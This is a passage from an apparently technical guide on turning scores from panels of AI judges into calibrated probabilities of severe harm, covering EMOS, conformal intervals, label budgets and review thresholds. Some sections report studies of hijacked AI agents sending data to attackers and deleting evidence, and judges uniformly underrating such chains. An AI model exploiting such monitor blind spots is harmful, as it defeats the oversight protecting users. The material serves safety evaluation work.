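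1. Choose a threshold, such as 8, and mark each labelled item 1 if its label reaches the threshold and 0 if not.
2. Sort the items by panel mean.
3. Wherever the marks fall as the panel mean rises, replace the neighbours concerned with their average, and continue until the values never fall.
4. Repeat for every other threshold. Together, the results form a distribution for each panel mean.

Six invented items show the result for two thresholds:

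| Panel mean | Label | Chance of 4 or more | Chance of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 8 | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 7 | 9 | 100% | 100% |

The marks for 8 or more are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The fourth and fifth are in the wrong order, so both become 50%.

In the last row, the chance of severe harm is 100% because of a single label. Even with a few hundred labels, the method would remain overconfident at the top of the scale, where labels are scarce. It also can't easily use disagreement among the judges, because a wider spread makes both very low and very high labels more likely. However, the developer has no settings to choose, so the method is a good check on EMOS. If it clearly beats EMOS on held-out items, the straight line or the normal curve probably doesn't fit the data. Subasic and colleagues' comparison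 covers only ordinary isotonic regression, which returns an adjusted score.

### Turning repeated votes into probabilities

Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the fitting method closest to that of EMOS. They ask one model several times which of two answers is better, allowing ties, and convert the votes into probabilities for the human verdict. They choose the coefficients for this conversion that minimise the discrete form of the CRPS.

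The model has two inputs, which play roughly the roles of the panel's mean and spread in EMOS. If n votes include c₊ for the first answer, c₋ for the second and c₀ ties, the inputs are

$$s=\tfrac12\ln\frac{c_++1}{c_-+1},\qquad t=\ln\frac{c_0+1}{n+1}$$

The probabilities of a human preference for the first answer, for the second and of a tie are then proportional to

$$e^{\beta s},\qquad e^{-\beta s},\qquad e^{\eta_0+\gamma t}$$

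so there are three coefficients to fit: β, η₀ and γ. Suppose that 12 votes split 7 to 2 with 3 ties, and that β = 1, η₀ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5.

1. The inputs are s = ½ ln(8/3) = 0.49 and t = ln(4/13) = −1.18.
2. The three terms are 1.63, 0.61 and 0.91, which add up to 3.16.
3. Dividing each term by the total gives 52% for the first answer, 19% for the second and 29% for a tie.

The raw votes would have given 58%, 17% and 25%. A judge with less reliable votes would get a smaller β and more even probabilities.

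On the one safety task among the eight in the experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash with four samples per item had an average error of 0.319 with this method and 0.373 with a majority vote. Choosing the wrong answer counts as an error of 2, and confusing a preference with a tie counts as 1. With 12 samples, the errors were 0.285 and 0.402, so the extra samples helped only the method that had learned from labels. This method also had the lowest error of six ways of combining samples on the other seven tasks. The majority vote uses no labels, so part of the gain comes from the extra information in the labels.

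These errors describe the final choices, so a developer who needs the probabilities would have to check their calibration separately. The natural counterpart for an 11-step severity scale is the ordered logistic model.

### Conformal intervals for one judge

Conformal prediction turns any adjusted score into an interval with a chosen coverage, such as 90%, by measuring how far past scores missed their labels:

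1. Fit the score adjustment on some of the labelled items.
2. Take n other labelled items and compute the distance between each adjusted score and its label.
3. Sort the distances and pick the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add this distance to the new item's adjusted score, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

With 19 items, the distance to use is the 18th smallest. If it is 2.4 and the adjusted score is 4.26, as in the EMOS example, the interval runs from 1.86 to 6.66, which contains the whole-number labels 2 through 6.

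The reasoning is the same as for the rank histogram. If the new item is exchangeable with the other 19, its distance is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 18. This holds however the errors are distributed and however accurate the judge is. A judge that scored at random would also get 90% coverage, but with very wide intervals.

In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine conformal methods on summaries and written reasoning. The methods took as input a judge's token probabilities for the scores 1 to 5. Each of the 1,600 news summaries had ratings on four qualities, averaged over three people, while the four reasoning datasets had only about 200 items each. The researchers randomly split each dataset into halves for fitting and testing, and repeated this 30 times. The table shows the average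 interval width and coverage for GPT-4o mini with a coverage target of 90%. The widest possible interval is 4.

| Method | Fluency of summaries | Coherence of summaries | Reading questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1.44, 92.9% | 2.87, 93.2% | 3.82, 96.7% | 3.53, 95.7% |
| Neural network with bins | 0.92, 89.4% | 2.62, 89.6% | 2.43, 84.7% | 2.15, 85.1% |
| Conditional histogram | 0.94, 88.9% | 2.41, 83.0% | 1.86, 68.9% | 1.98, 78.7% |

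The boosted trees predict quantiles directly, so they are the closest published method to a quantile regression forest on a judge's output. With about 100 labels for fitting, their intervals spanned nearly the whole scale. This is consistent with the weather trials, in which forests needed far more data than EMOS. The neural network divides the scale into small bins and estimates a probability for each, so it produces a full distribution before reducing it to an interval. A developer could keep that distribution, but Sheng and colleagues evaluated the intervals.

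Even with 800 labels, an interval for coherence covered about two-thirds of the scale. Sheng and colleagues also built intervals around the score of one randomly chosen rater. In the run they compare, the rater's intervals for coherence were 2.0 points wide with 95.6% coverage, while those from the three judges were 2.2 to 2.7 points wide with 86% to 90% coverage. This contradicts their conclusion that the neural network consistently matches or beats the rater's intervals, although the rater had an advantage because the rater's own score made up a third of the average that the intervals were meant to cover.

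The average coverage of 69% on the reasoning tasks means that the experiment departed somehow from the procedure in the proof, because the splits were random and the guarantee holds even for small samples. The small size of the datasets, which Sheng and colleagues offer as the explanation, therefore doesn't account for the low coverage. Perhaps the software measured the models' errors on some of the same items it used to fit them. A developer should make sure that the two sets of items don't overlap.

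Sheng and colleagues recommend moving each end of the interval to the nearest possible rating, so that 2.2 to 3.9 becomes 2 to 4. When GPT-4o mini judged the relevance of summaries, this raised the coverage of the neural network's intervals from 89.7% to 93.4%, because many labels had been just outside them. The average width stayed at 1.97.

### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to average coverage over all items. If 80% of a developer's items are insults and 20% are requests about weapons, intervals that contain 95% of the labels for insults and 70% of those for weapons have an overall coverage of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which meets the guarantee. If 6% of items are severe, the intervals could miss the labels of all of them and still reach 90% coverage by containing 96% of the other labels. Judges that avoid the top of the scale could produce nearly this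 result.

A developer can get a guarantee for each category by computing the distances separately for each one. This takes at least 9 labels per category for 90% coverage and 99 labels for 99% coverage, because with fewer the formula requires a distance larger than any observed. A developer can't group items by true severity in the same way, because it isn't known at prediction time, so the closest substitute is to group them by the panel's score.

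The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of labels. For a particular set of 100 labels, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and for a set of 30, by about five.

Most importantly, the new items must be exchangeable with the labelled ones. Sheng and colleagues tested a violation of this requirement by fitting intervals on news summaries and applying them to dialogue summaries, and the reverse. Although the two datasets share the same four qualities and the same scale, coverage fell to between 18% and 93%, depending on the judge, the quality and the direction, and was mostly well below 90%. Intervals fitted with labels for one kind of harm may therefore be unreliable for another.

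An interval also doesn't give the probability of a particular severity. An interval of 2 to 6 with 90% coverage leaves 10% outside, but that 10% could be mostly above 6 or mostly below 2.

### Conformal intervals for several judges

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) extends the method to panels, using the same datasets and the same three judges. Each judge first gets its own interval. The method averages the lower ends and the upper ends separately, giving more weight to judges that have agreed with the others, and then uses a further set of labels to widen or narrow the result. With equal weights, intervals of 2 to 5, 3 to 6 and 4 to 8 would give 3 to 6.3 before that last step. Favoring judges that agree seems unwise when judges share mistakes, because the one that differs from the rest may be correct.

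Liu proves that the final intervals have at least the chosen coverage on average. But with the conditional histogram method, the panel's intervals contained only 71% of the labels on one reasoning dataset, against a target of 90%. Before rounding to possible ratings, the panel's coverage in all 56 combinations of method and task was within about one percentage point of the average of the three judges' separate coverages. The final step apparently had almost no effect, since it should have brought all 56 coverages close to 90% if it worked as described.

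The best single judge also had narrower intervals than the panel on all eight tasks when Sheng and colleagues used the neural network with bins, the most efficient method in their tests. Liu concludes that using several judges makes the intervals more stable. That is true in the limited sense that an average is never as bad as the worst judge, which is still somewhat useful if the developer can't tell in advance which judge is worst.

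A more promising approach, though apparently untested on judges, is to combine the scores first and then apply conformal prediction once. The developer would fit EMOS to the whole panel, divide the size of each held-out error by the predicted standard deviation, and use the 90th percentile of these ratios to set the interval's width. If that percentile is 1.7, the EMOS example with a mean of 4.26 and a standard deviation of 1.50 gets an interval from 1.7 to 6.8. An item with a smaller predicted standard deviation would get a narrower interval.

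### How many labels a panel needs

A calibration method needs more labels the more freely it can combine the judges' scores. The most flexible option is a joint table, which stores the average human label for every combination of scores. It can represent any pattern, including one judge being right only when another disagrees. But seven judges giving yes-or-no verdicts produce 128 combinations, and five judges giving whole-number scores from 0 to 10 produce 161,051. Most combinations will not occur among a few hundred labelled items.

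*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compares joint tables with simpler combinations of the judges' scores, such as a weighted sum. The comparison uses seven judges and four benchmarks, with several label budgets per benchmark. Both kinds of method return a single expected label, which is a probability for yes-or-no labels and an adjusted score for graded ones. The simpler combinations had lower squared error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 11.

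In their theory, ignoring constants, the estimation error of a table with M combinations is about M ln M / n for n labels, while a bound for a weighted sum of K judges is √(K/n). By these estimates, adding a seventh judge with yes-or-no verdicts doubles M, so the table needs more than twice as many labels to keep its error the same, while the weighted sum needs only a sixth more.

Tables can be more accurate when the labels depend on combinations of scores. In a simulation where the labels depended jointly on six judges' scores, the table's squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as the labels came to cover all the combinations. A forest is a compromise between the two methods because its leaves merge similar combinations, so it will presumably need an intermediate number of labels.

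Zhu and colleagues also point out that, besides the labels used for fitting, the developer needs some to choose the judges and others to choose between the fitted candidates. The error from that last choice grows roughly with √(ln C / n) for C candidates and n validation labels. With 100 labels, going from 21 candidates to 42 raises the error by about 11%, while halving the labels raises it by 41%, so trying a few more methods adds much less error than cutting the validation set.

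For score adjustment alone, few labels are enough. Subasic and colleagues found that fitting on all the available labels instead of a tenth of them reduced the average error by only 4.3%. Based on the sizes of their datasets, a tenth is very roughly 60 to 170 labels for each judge and rubric. When they updated the methods one label or one batch at a time, stopping after 200 labels typically left the error 5% to 6% above the lowest in the run, and stopping after 100 left it about 9% above. Even with more labels, none of the methods worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each item has its own rubric. Ten kinds of harm with ten different rubrics might cause the same problem, which is a reason to fit them separately or let them share information, as in Morandi's version for several rubrics.

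Predictive distributions need more labels than adjusted scores do, especially in the tail. If 6% of items are severe, a sample of 100 labeled items contains about six severe ones, and even the estimate of the overall rate of severe harm has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points.

### Choosing a method by purpose and label count

The table combines these results with those for EMOS and forests. The label counts are rough estimates for a random sample of the items the developer will score. "Inference" marks advice that no published experiment on judges has tested directly.

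| Purpose | Labels | Method | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which items people review first | None | Panel mean | An increasing adjustment of the mean can't change the order |
| Compare average severity between systems | 50 to 200 | Linear adjustment | Tested on quality ratings and a simulated judge; inference for harm |
| Give a range with a stated average coverage | 200 or more | Conformal interval around the adjusted panel mean | Tested on single judges of text quality; inference for panels and harm |
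| Estimate the chance of severe harm for each item | 200 to 1,000 | EMOS, with constant width unless the spread improves held-out predictions | Inference from weather forecasts and Morandi's simulation |
| The same, with errors that depend on the kind of item | 1,000 or more | Quantile regression forest | Inference from weather forecasts |
| Check the shape of the EMOS distribution | 300 or more | Isotonic distributional regression | Inference |

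Quantile matching isn't in the table because a regression on the same labels also shows whether the judge is informative. It could still be useful when a developer has human ratings for one set of items and judge scores for a similar set, with no items in common.

With fewer than 200 labels, a developer who needs probabilities for individual items can still fit the constant-width version of EMOS, which has only three coefficients. Its estimates at the top of the scale would depend almost entirely on the assumed normal curve, so collecting more labels on high-scoring items would probably help more than switching to another method.

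## Estimating and acting on the probability of severe harm

To decide whether to block an answer or send it to a reviewer, a developer mainly needs the predicted probability of severe harm. The labels provide less evidence for this probability than for the rest of the predictive distribution, because few answers are labeled severe.

### How good average calibration can hide a bad tail

Suppose that 1% of items are severe and a model gives every item a 0.1% probability of being severe. Its 80% and 90% intervals may still have the right coverage, since they leave out far more than 1% of outcomes. The Brier score for whether an item is severe also hardly changes. Its expected value rises by the square of the error in the probability, 0.009² = 0.00008, which is less than 1% of the correct forecast's expected score of 0.0099. The logarithmic score for the same outcome gets 25% worse, which makes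 the error easier to detect, but a single severe item with a predicted probability of zero makes this score infinite.

Rain forecasts show the problem in practice. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) corrected one-day forecasts for 112 European stations with two versions of EMOS. One used a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a much longer upper tail. The logistic version was much better calibrated overall than the raw ensemble, and its average CRPS was about 1% better than the other version's. But its tail was too light, so it was unreliable for heavy rain. The extreme value version was much more reliable for heavy rain, though not perfectly so. Even with 81,548 forecasts, only about 400 cases exceeded the highest threshold of 15 mm.

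Allen and colleagues also cite a proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably detect a wrong tail, because some forecast with the wrong tail always scores almost as well as the true distribution. This matters less for a severity scale that stops at 10, because "8 or more" is a single event, and a wrong probability for it can be detected with enough labels.

### How many labels a rare harm needs

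If 0.2% of items are severe, a random sample of 500 labeled items has a 37% chance (0.998⁵⁰⁰) of containing no severe ones. A developer who finds none can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.6%, which is three times the true rate.

For a true rate p and a relative standard error r, the number of random labels required is

$$n=\frac{1-p}{p\,r^2}$$

Estimating a severe-harm rate of 1% with a relative standard error of 20% requires 0.99/(0.01 × 0.04) = 2,475 labels, about 25 of them severe. A rate of 0.2% requires 12,475. These labels are only enough to estimate the overall rate, and predicting which items are severe requires more.

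Small counts also make comparisons between systems unreliable. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) graded the actions of AI agents that attackers tried to hijack, on a scale from L0 (no harm) to L6. One defence reduced the share of successful attacks on GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%, but runs at the top two levels rose from one in 50 to three in 50. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the defence made the worst cases worse. But if those four runs had been split at random between the defended and undefended groups, the defended group would have received at least three of them 31% of the time.

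### Oversampling suspected severe items

The judges' scores can help focus labeling on the items most likely to be severe. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a risk score to help select the sample, but never as a label. Each labeled item's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, as in the earlier example of blocked outputs.

Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs, of which 200 are severe, and the developer can afford 500 labels:

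| Panel mean | Outputs | Severe outputs | Labels | Weight | Severe labels expected | Estimated severe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 1,000 | 150 | 100 | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| 4 to below 7 | 9,000 | 45 | 200 | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Below 4 | 90,000 | 5 | 200 | 450 | 0.01 | 5 |

If the developer labelled 500 items chosen at random, the estimated rate would have a relative standard error of 100%. Here it is 37%, which would take about 3,600 labels with random sampling. The best number of labels for a group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is its rate of severe items. The developer can guess p at first and update it after each round of labelling.

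As in the earlier example, most of the labels go to outputs with lower scores, where a single severe label can dominate the estimate. A severe label in the lowest group, which has a probability of about 1%, would add 450 outputs to the estimate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) refines the scheme by also favouring the most suspicious items within each group. The groups protect the estimate when the scores are badly calibrated.

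The developer should use the same weights when fitting the model. For EMOS, this means multiplying each item's CRPS by its weight before averaging. Without weights, the sample above would suggest that 3.2% of outputs are severe instead of 0.2%. The distortion is smaller for a model that already uses the panel mean, since choosing items by their scores doesn't change how labels relate to scores. An unweighted fit can then be acceptable if the model's formula holds across the whole range of scores, but not if some items were included because they were already known to be harmful, for example from complaints.

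Because of the weighting, these 500 labels are only as useful as about 244 random ones for common severities. A developer who also needs a good fit in the middle of the scale should make the weights less extreme.

### How quickly severe errors become rare

The tail probability of a normal distribution shrinks by a larger factor with each additional standard deviation. Exceeding the mean by more than three standard deviations is 17 times less likely than exceeding it by more than two, and exceeding it by more than four is 43 times less likely than by more than three. An exponential tail shrinks by the same factor at each step. If the tail of the real errors shrinks more slowly than a normal tail, Gaussian EMOS will put too little probability on the worst outcomes, even if its variance is right.

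*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) measured how quickly factual errors become rarer as they become more serious. Pairs of AI judges scored answers from 21 open-weight models to 10,000 questions, from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a confident fabrication. An exponential curve wasn't the best fit for 17 of the models, and Wang describes the tails as heavier than exponential. Models with the same error rate could have very different tails. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6% of the questions, but in the fitted curves, the number of errors fell with each extra point of severity by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13 for Ministral-14B.

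The slopes of these curves are less reliable than the general pattern. Across the 21 models, the slopes had almost no relation to the share of errors that were severe (a rank correlation of 0.13). Wang also argues that AI judges compress the severe end of the scale, but the slopes don't obviously support this. They ranged from 0.72 to 1.27 for human ratings and from 0.57 to 1.31 for the judges' ratings.

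A heavy tail in the severity labels across all items doesn't prove that EMOS's predictive distribution has the wrong tail, because EMOS predicts each label given the panel's scores. If the judges give the severe items high scores, the remaining errors could be close to normal. The errors are more likely to have long tails if the judges underrate the same severe items.

### Joining a forest to a heavy-tailed distribution

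A quantile regression forest can't predict a severity above the worst one in its training labels. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2017), in *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting*, dealt with this by fitting a curve to each distribution that the forest produced. For positive amounts of rain, they used an extended generalised Pareto distribution:

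$$P(Y\le y)=\left[1-\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right]^{\kappa}$$

Here σ sets the scale, κ shapes the distribution near zero, and ξ sets how slowly the upper tail falls. With κ = 1 and σ = 1, the chance of exceeding 4 is 1.8% when ξ is close to 0 (an exponential tail) and 5.3% when ξ is 0.2.

The method has three steps:

1. Run the forest as usual and obtain the weighted past outcomes for the new case.
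2. Set the probability of no rain to the share of dry cases among them.
3. Compute three weighted averages of the outcomes, which give different emphasis to high and low values, and solve for the σ, κ and ξ that reproduce them.

They tested it on six-hour rainfall at 87 French stations from 2012 to 2015. Gradient forests, the other type in the table, choose splits that separate quantiles.

| Method | Average CRPS |
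|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.469 |
| Best of three EMOS versions | 0.422 |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.421 |
| The same with the Pareto distribution | 0.414 |
| Gradient forest | 0.413 |
| The same with the Pareto distribution | 0.413 |

The average CRPS improved only slightly for the quantile regression forest and hardly at all for the gradient forest. The main benefit was for rain above 15 mm, where both extended forests offered a better trade-off between detected events and false alarms. This doesn't show that their probabilities were right, and Taillardat and colleagues say they had too few extreme cases to check. The extended forests' distributions were also slightly too wide overall.

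On a severity scale from 0 to 10, any probability the Pareto curve puts above 10 would count as 10, so the curve seems better suited to a loss with no upper limit, such as money. A simpler option for a bounded scale is to mix the forest's distribution with the weighted distribution of all labels. If the forest assigns no probability to a 9 or 10, and 2% of all items are that severe, a mixture with 95% of the weight on the forest gives those scores a probability of 0.1%. This is crude but better than zero, and the developer can choose the mixing weight on held-out items.

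### Training EMOS on the upper end

A different way to improve the tail is to change the score that the fit minimises. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only the part of the integral above a threshold τ:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}_\tau(F,y)=\int_\tau^\infty\bigl(F(t)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le t\}\bigr)^2\,dt$$

For whole-number severities and τ = 7, this is the sum of the Brier scores for reaching 8, 9 and 10. Suppose the predicted probabilities are 15%, 5% and 1%. A label of 9 gives 0.85² + 0.95² + 0.01² = 1.63, while any label of 7 or less gives 0.15² + 0.05² + 0.01² = 0.025. The score ignores differences between mild outcomes but still penalises false alarms, so it remains proper.

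*Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (Wessel, Ferro and colleagues, 2025) fitted EMOS this way to wind forecasts for 124 British stations. With the threshold at each station's 90th percentile, the threshold-weighted score on new data improved by about 1.3% on average, but the ordinary CRPS got worse by 3.6% with a truncated normal distribution and 2.9% with a truncated logistic one. EMOS has too few coefficients to fit the middle and the tail equally well, so improving the fit in the tail makes it worse in the middle.

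Adding the threshold-weighted score to the ordinary CRPS reduces the trade-off between them. With a weight of 20 on the threshold-weighted score, the truncated normal version kept nearly all of the improvement in the tail, and its ordinary CRPS worsened by only 1.6%.

The method needs a lot of data. When Wessel and colleagues fitted the model to single stations, with about 640 days of data each, the threshold-weighted score hardly improved, though calibration for extreme winds usually did. A developer with 500 labels can expect little from this method, especially since severe harm is much rarer than one case in ten. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, found that neural networks, though more flexible, also gave miscalibrated forecasts of extreme winds. Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration during training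 helped, but again made forecasts of ordinary conditions worse.

### Why severe cases alone are a misleading test

Ranking models by the probability they gave a serious incident, as people naturally do after one happens, rewards exaggeration. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster knows the true mean of each outcome's distribution, another always predicts the long-run average of 0, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to the true mean every time.

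| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true mean | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but the best on the largest outcomes, because testing only on those outcomes leaves out nearly all of its false alarms.

Giving severe cases extra weight has the same effect as dropping some mild ones. Suppose the true chance of severe harm is 5% and severe labels count 20 times as much as others. The forecaster then gets the best expected weighted Brier score by reporting 0.05 × 20/(0.05 × 20 + 0.95) = 51%. When Wessel and colleagues gave high winds extra weight in this way, their model's CRPS improved by 26% on extreme cases, but its Brier score for predicting whether an extreme would occur worsened by 18% over all cases. Oversampling extremes before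 training had a similar result.

Sampling weights have the opposite effect, because they restore the true proportions. To compare models fairly, the developer therefore needs to either use all the labelled items with their sampling weights or select items by their predictions. For example, the developer can take every item with a predicted chance of severe harm of at least 10% and count how many were severe.

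### Chains of actions that all three judges underrated

The agents in Owiredu-Ashley's study could send emails, edit files and grant access. L4 on the severity scale means an action affected another party, and L6 means a chain of escalating harmful actions, such as sending data to an attacker and then deleting the sent message. Three judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, rated 188 runs. A program that checked each action against the attacker's goal supplied the reference scores.

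The judges agreed closely with each other (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.91) and scored slightly too high on average. Yet all three rated every L6 chain as L4. There were only three such chains, so the finding needs testing on a larger sample. The prompt may be part of the cause, because it told the judges to score the single worst outcome, while L6 depends on a sequence of actions.

This is the most dangerous kind of error for a predictive distribution, because the spread is zero and the panel's scores don't distinguish these chains from ordinary L4 runs. If the judges had correctly scored all 79 runs with a reference score of L4 and made no false alarms, 3 of the 82 runs with a unanimous L4 would be escalating chains. From the scores alone, a calibrated model could only give each of the 82 runs the same 3.7% probability of being one. An extra input, such as whether a deletion followed an external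 message, might separate them. A developer who can already describe the dangerous pattern should check for it directly instead of relying on a forest to learn it from three examples.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Some failures may never appear in an evaluation set but still occur in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a harmful response that is likely for only one prompt in a hundred million. A million test prompts would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion deployment prompts would include about a hundred. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that even OpenAI's simulations of deployment lose resolution for sufficiently rare events.

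In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the test prompts most likely to produce an unwanted behaviour. For every test prompt, they estimate p, the probability that the model shows the behaviour, and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare each score is.

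Suppose one prompt in 100 has a score of at least −1.5 (p ≥ 1.1%), and one in 1,000 has a score of at least −1.0 (p ≥ 6.6%). If the score rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in rarity, one prompt in 100,000 has a score of at least 0 (p ≥ 37%). The forecast is therefore that a larger deployment would include prompts that regularly cause the behaviour, even though the evaluation contained none.

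Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, among other behaviours. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their tests of the worst prompt for one specific harmful output, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The evaluation and deployment prompts in these tests came from the same source.

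Schwarzer and Niekum later applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters. They explain that a forecast can fail this way when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the evaluation set, because the line then describes only the more common kinds. Fine-tuning the model could reduce the error, but a developer who accesses a model through an interface usually can't do that.

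Wang found a similar problem with severity. Extrapolating from errors on easy questions predicted too few severe errors on hard questions for 17 of the 21 models and too many for none. The whole severity distribution was higher on the hard questions, and this shift could not be inferred from the easy ones.

Importance sampling can sometimes replace extrapolation. It makes harmful outputs more common in the sample, then reduces their weight in the estimate to compensate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 outputs sampled this way gave about the same estimate for most queries as 10,000 ordinary outputs. The method can only find harms that it makes more common, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation.

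These methods are more useful for deciding how much monitoring a deployment needs, since none of them predicts how severe a particular output is. Their forecasts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### When to intervene

Suppose an intervention costs C and prevents a loss of L if the output is severe. Without it, the expected loss is pL, where p is the probability of severe harm. The developer should intervene when pL is greater than C:

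$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

If a human review costs $50 and catching a severe output prevents a loss of $1,000, review is worthwhile when the probability of severe harm exceeds 5%. If reviewers catch only 80% of severe outputs, reviewing a severe output prevents an average loss of $800, and the threshold rises to 6.25%. Blocking an output has a different cost and therefore a different threshold.

For the earlier item with judge scores of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, the estimated chance of severe harm (a score of 7 or more) was 3.4% under EMOS and 16.7% under the three-tree forest. At a threshold of 5%, the EMOS estimate supports letting the output through, while the forest estimate supports a review.

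The developer should first check that both models predict the same thing. The forest used whole-number labels. EMOS gives 6.7% for such labels, so if the target is a single person's rating, both predictions support a review. If the target is a pool mean, the 3.4% still applies, but the developer needs to refit the forest to pool means before comparing the two predictions.

If a real disagreement remains, the next step is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes:

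| True chance of severe harm | Expected loss without a review | Cheaper choice | Cost of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | $34 | No review | $16 |
| 16.7% | $167 | Review | $117 |

A review is worthwhile if the probability of severe harm is above 5%. The EMOS estimate is 3.4% and the forest's is 16.7%. The expected loss from skipping the review if the forest is right is about seven times the loss from doing it if EMOS is right. The review is therefore worthwhile if the forest's estimate should get more than 12% of the weight in an average of the two, since 0.88 × 3.4% + 0.12 × 16.7% = 5%. The forest's estimate is based on the equivalent of nine labels. If the EMOS estimate should get the weight of 50 labels, the average is 5.4%, which narrowly favours a review.

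Reviewing an output also produces a label, which helps with later items, whereas blocking it produces no label unless someone still rates it. The developer could collect about 50 labels for items on which the models disagree in this way. About two of the 50 should be severe if EMOS is right, and about eight if the forest is right.

A single threshold treats all severe outcomes as equally costly. When losses rise steeply, the developer can multiply the probability of each severity by its loss and intervene if the total exceeds C. Suppose that severities of 7, 8, 9 and 10 cost $200, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000. For the five-judge item and whole-number ratings, two versions of EMOS with the same mean and variance give these expected losses:

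| Severity | Normal distribution | Student-t, four degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | $10 | $6 |
| 8 | $13 | $11 |
| 9 | $21 | $42 |
| 10 | $23 | $387 |
| Total | $67 | $446 |

Both versions justify a $50 review, but only the second justifies a $200 intervention. The difference comes almost entirely from the probability of a severity of 10, which is 0.02% in the first version and 0.39% in the second. A few hundred labels are too few to show which is right. For harms this severe, the developer should work out the best decision under each distribution and, if the decisions differ, choose the more cautious one until targeted labels provide better evidence.

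## Checking the distribution and refitting it when judges or systems change

A predicted probability of severe harm is worth acting on only if it matches labels that played no part in the fit. A developer can check this in five steps:

1. Split the labels by source prompt or conversation.
2. Compare the CRPS on held-out items with that of two simpler forecasts.
3. Plot where the labels fall within their predicted distributions.
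4. Check the coverage of intervals and the threshold probabilities.
5. Repeat the fourth step for each harm category, language and type of system.

### Keeping near-copies together

Suppose 300 labels come from 100 conversations, with three answers from each. Every split has to keep all the answers from a conversation together, along with any reworded versions of the same prompt. In ten-fold cross-validation, each fit then uses 90 conversations and predicts the other ten. The same grouping applies when leaving items out of a random forest's trees.

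In each cross-validation fold, the developer should use only the training labels to repeat every choice that depends on labels, including the choice of judges, the score adjustment and the decision to fix d at 0. If the developer picks the panel using all 300 labels and cross-validates only the regression, the result will make the panel look better than it is.

Checking a model on its own training items can also hide distributions that are too narrow. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) explains that fitting a model to a label pulls the prediction towards that label, so the training labels are closer to the middle of their distributions than new labels would be.

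Related labels also carry less information than the same number of independent ones, and the formula for the effective number of judges gives the reduction. If the 300 labels cover three answers from each conversation, and the CRPS values of answers from the same conversation correlate at 0.6, the labels carry as much information as 300/(1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 136, independent ones.

### Comparing with two simpler forecasts

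One baseline predicts the overall distribution of the training labels for every item. If the panel doesn't predict better than that, the judges' scores contain no usable information about severity. The other baseline applies the same regression to the scores of the best single judge, which shows whether the other judges are worth the cost of running them. The developer has to choose that judge using the training data too.

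Suppose the average CRPS is 1.40 for the overall label distribution, 1.12 for the best single judge and 1.05 for the panel. The skill score, 1 minus the ratio of two CRPS values, is 25% against the first baseline and 6% against the second. A bootstrap shows how much of that could be luck:

1. Compute the difference in CRPS between the panel and the baseline for every held-out item.
2. Draw 100 conversations at random with replacement, keep all three answers from each, and average the differences.
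3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

If the panel's lead of 0.07 over the single judge has an interval from −0.02 to 0.16, there is no good evidence that the extra judges help. Computing the interval by resampling single answers instead of whole conversations would make it too narrow.

### The probability integral transform on a whole-number scale

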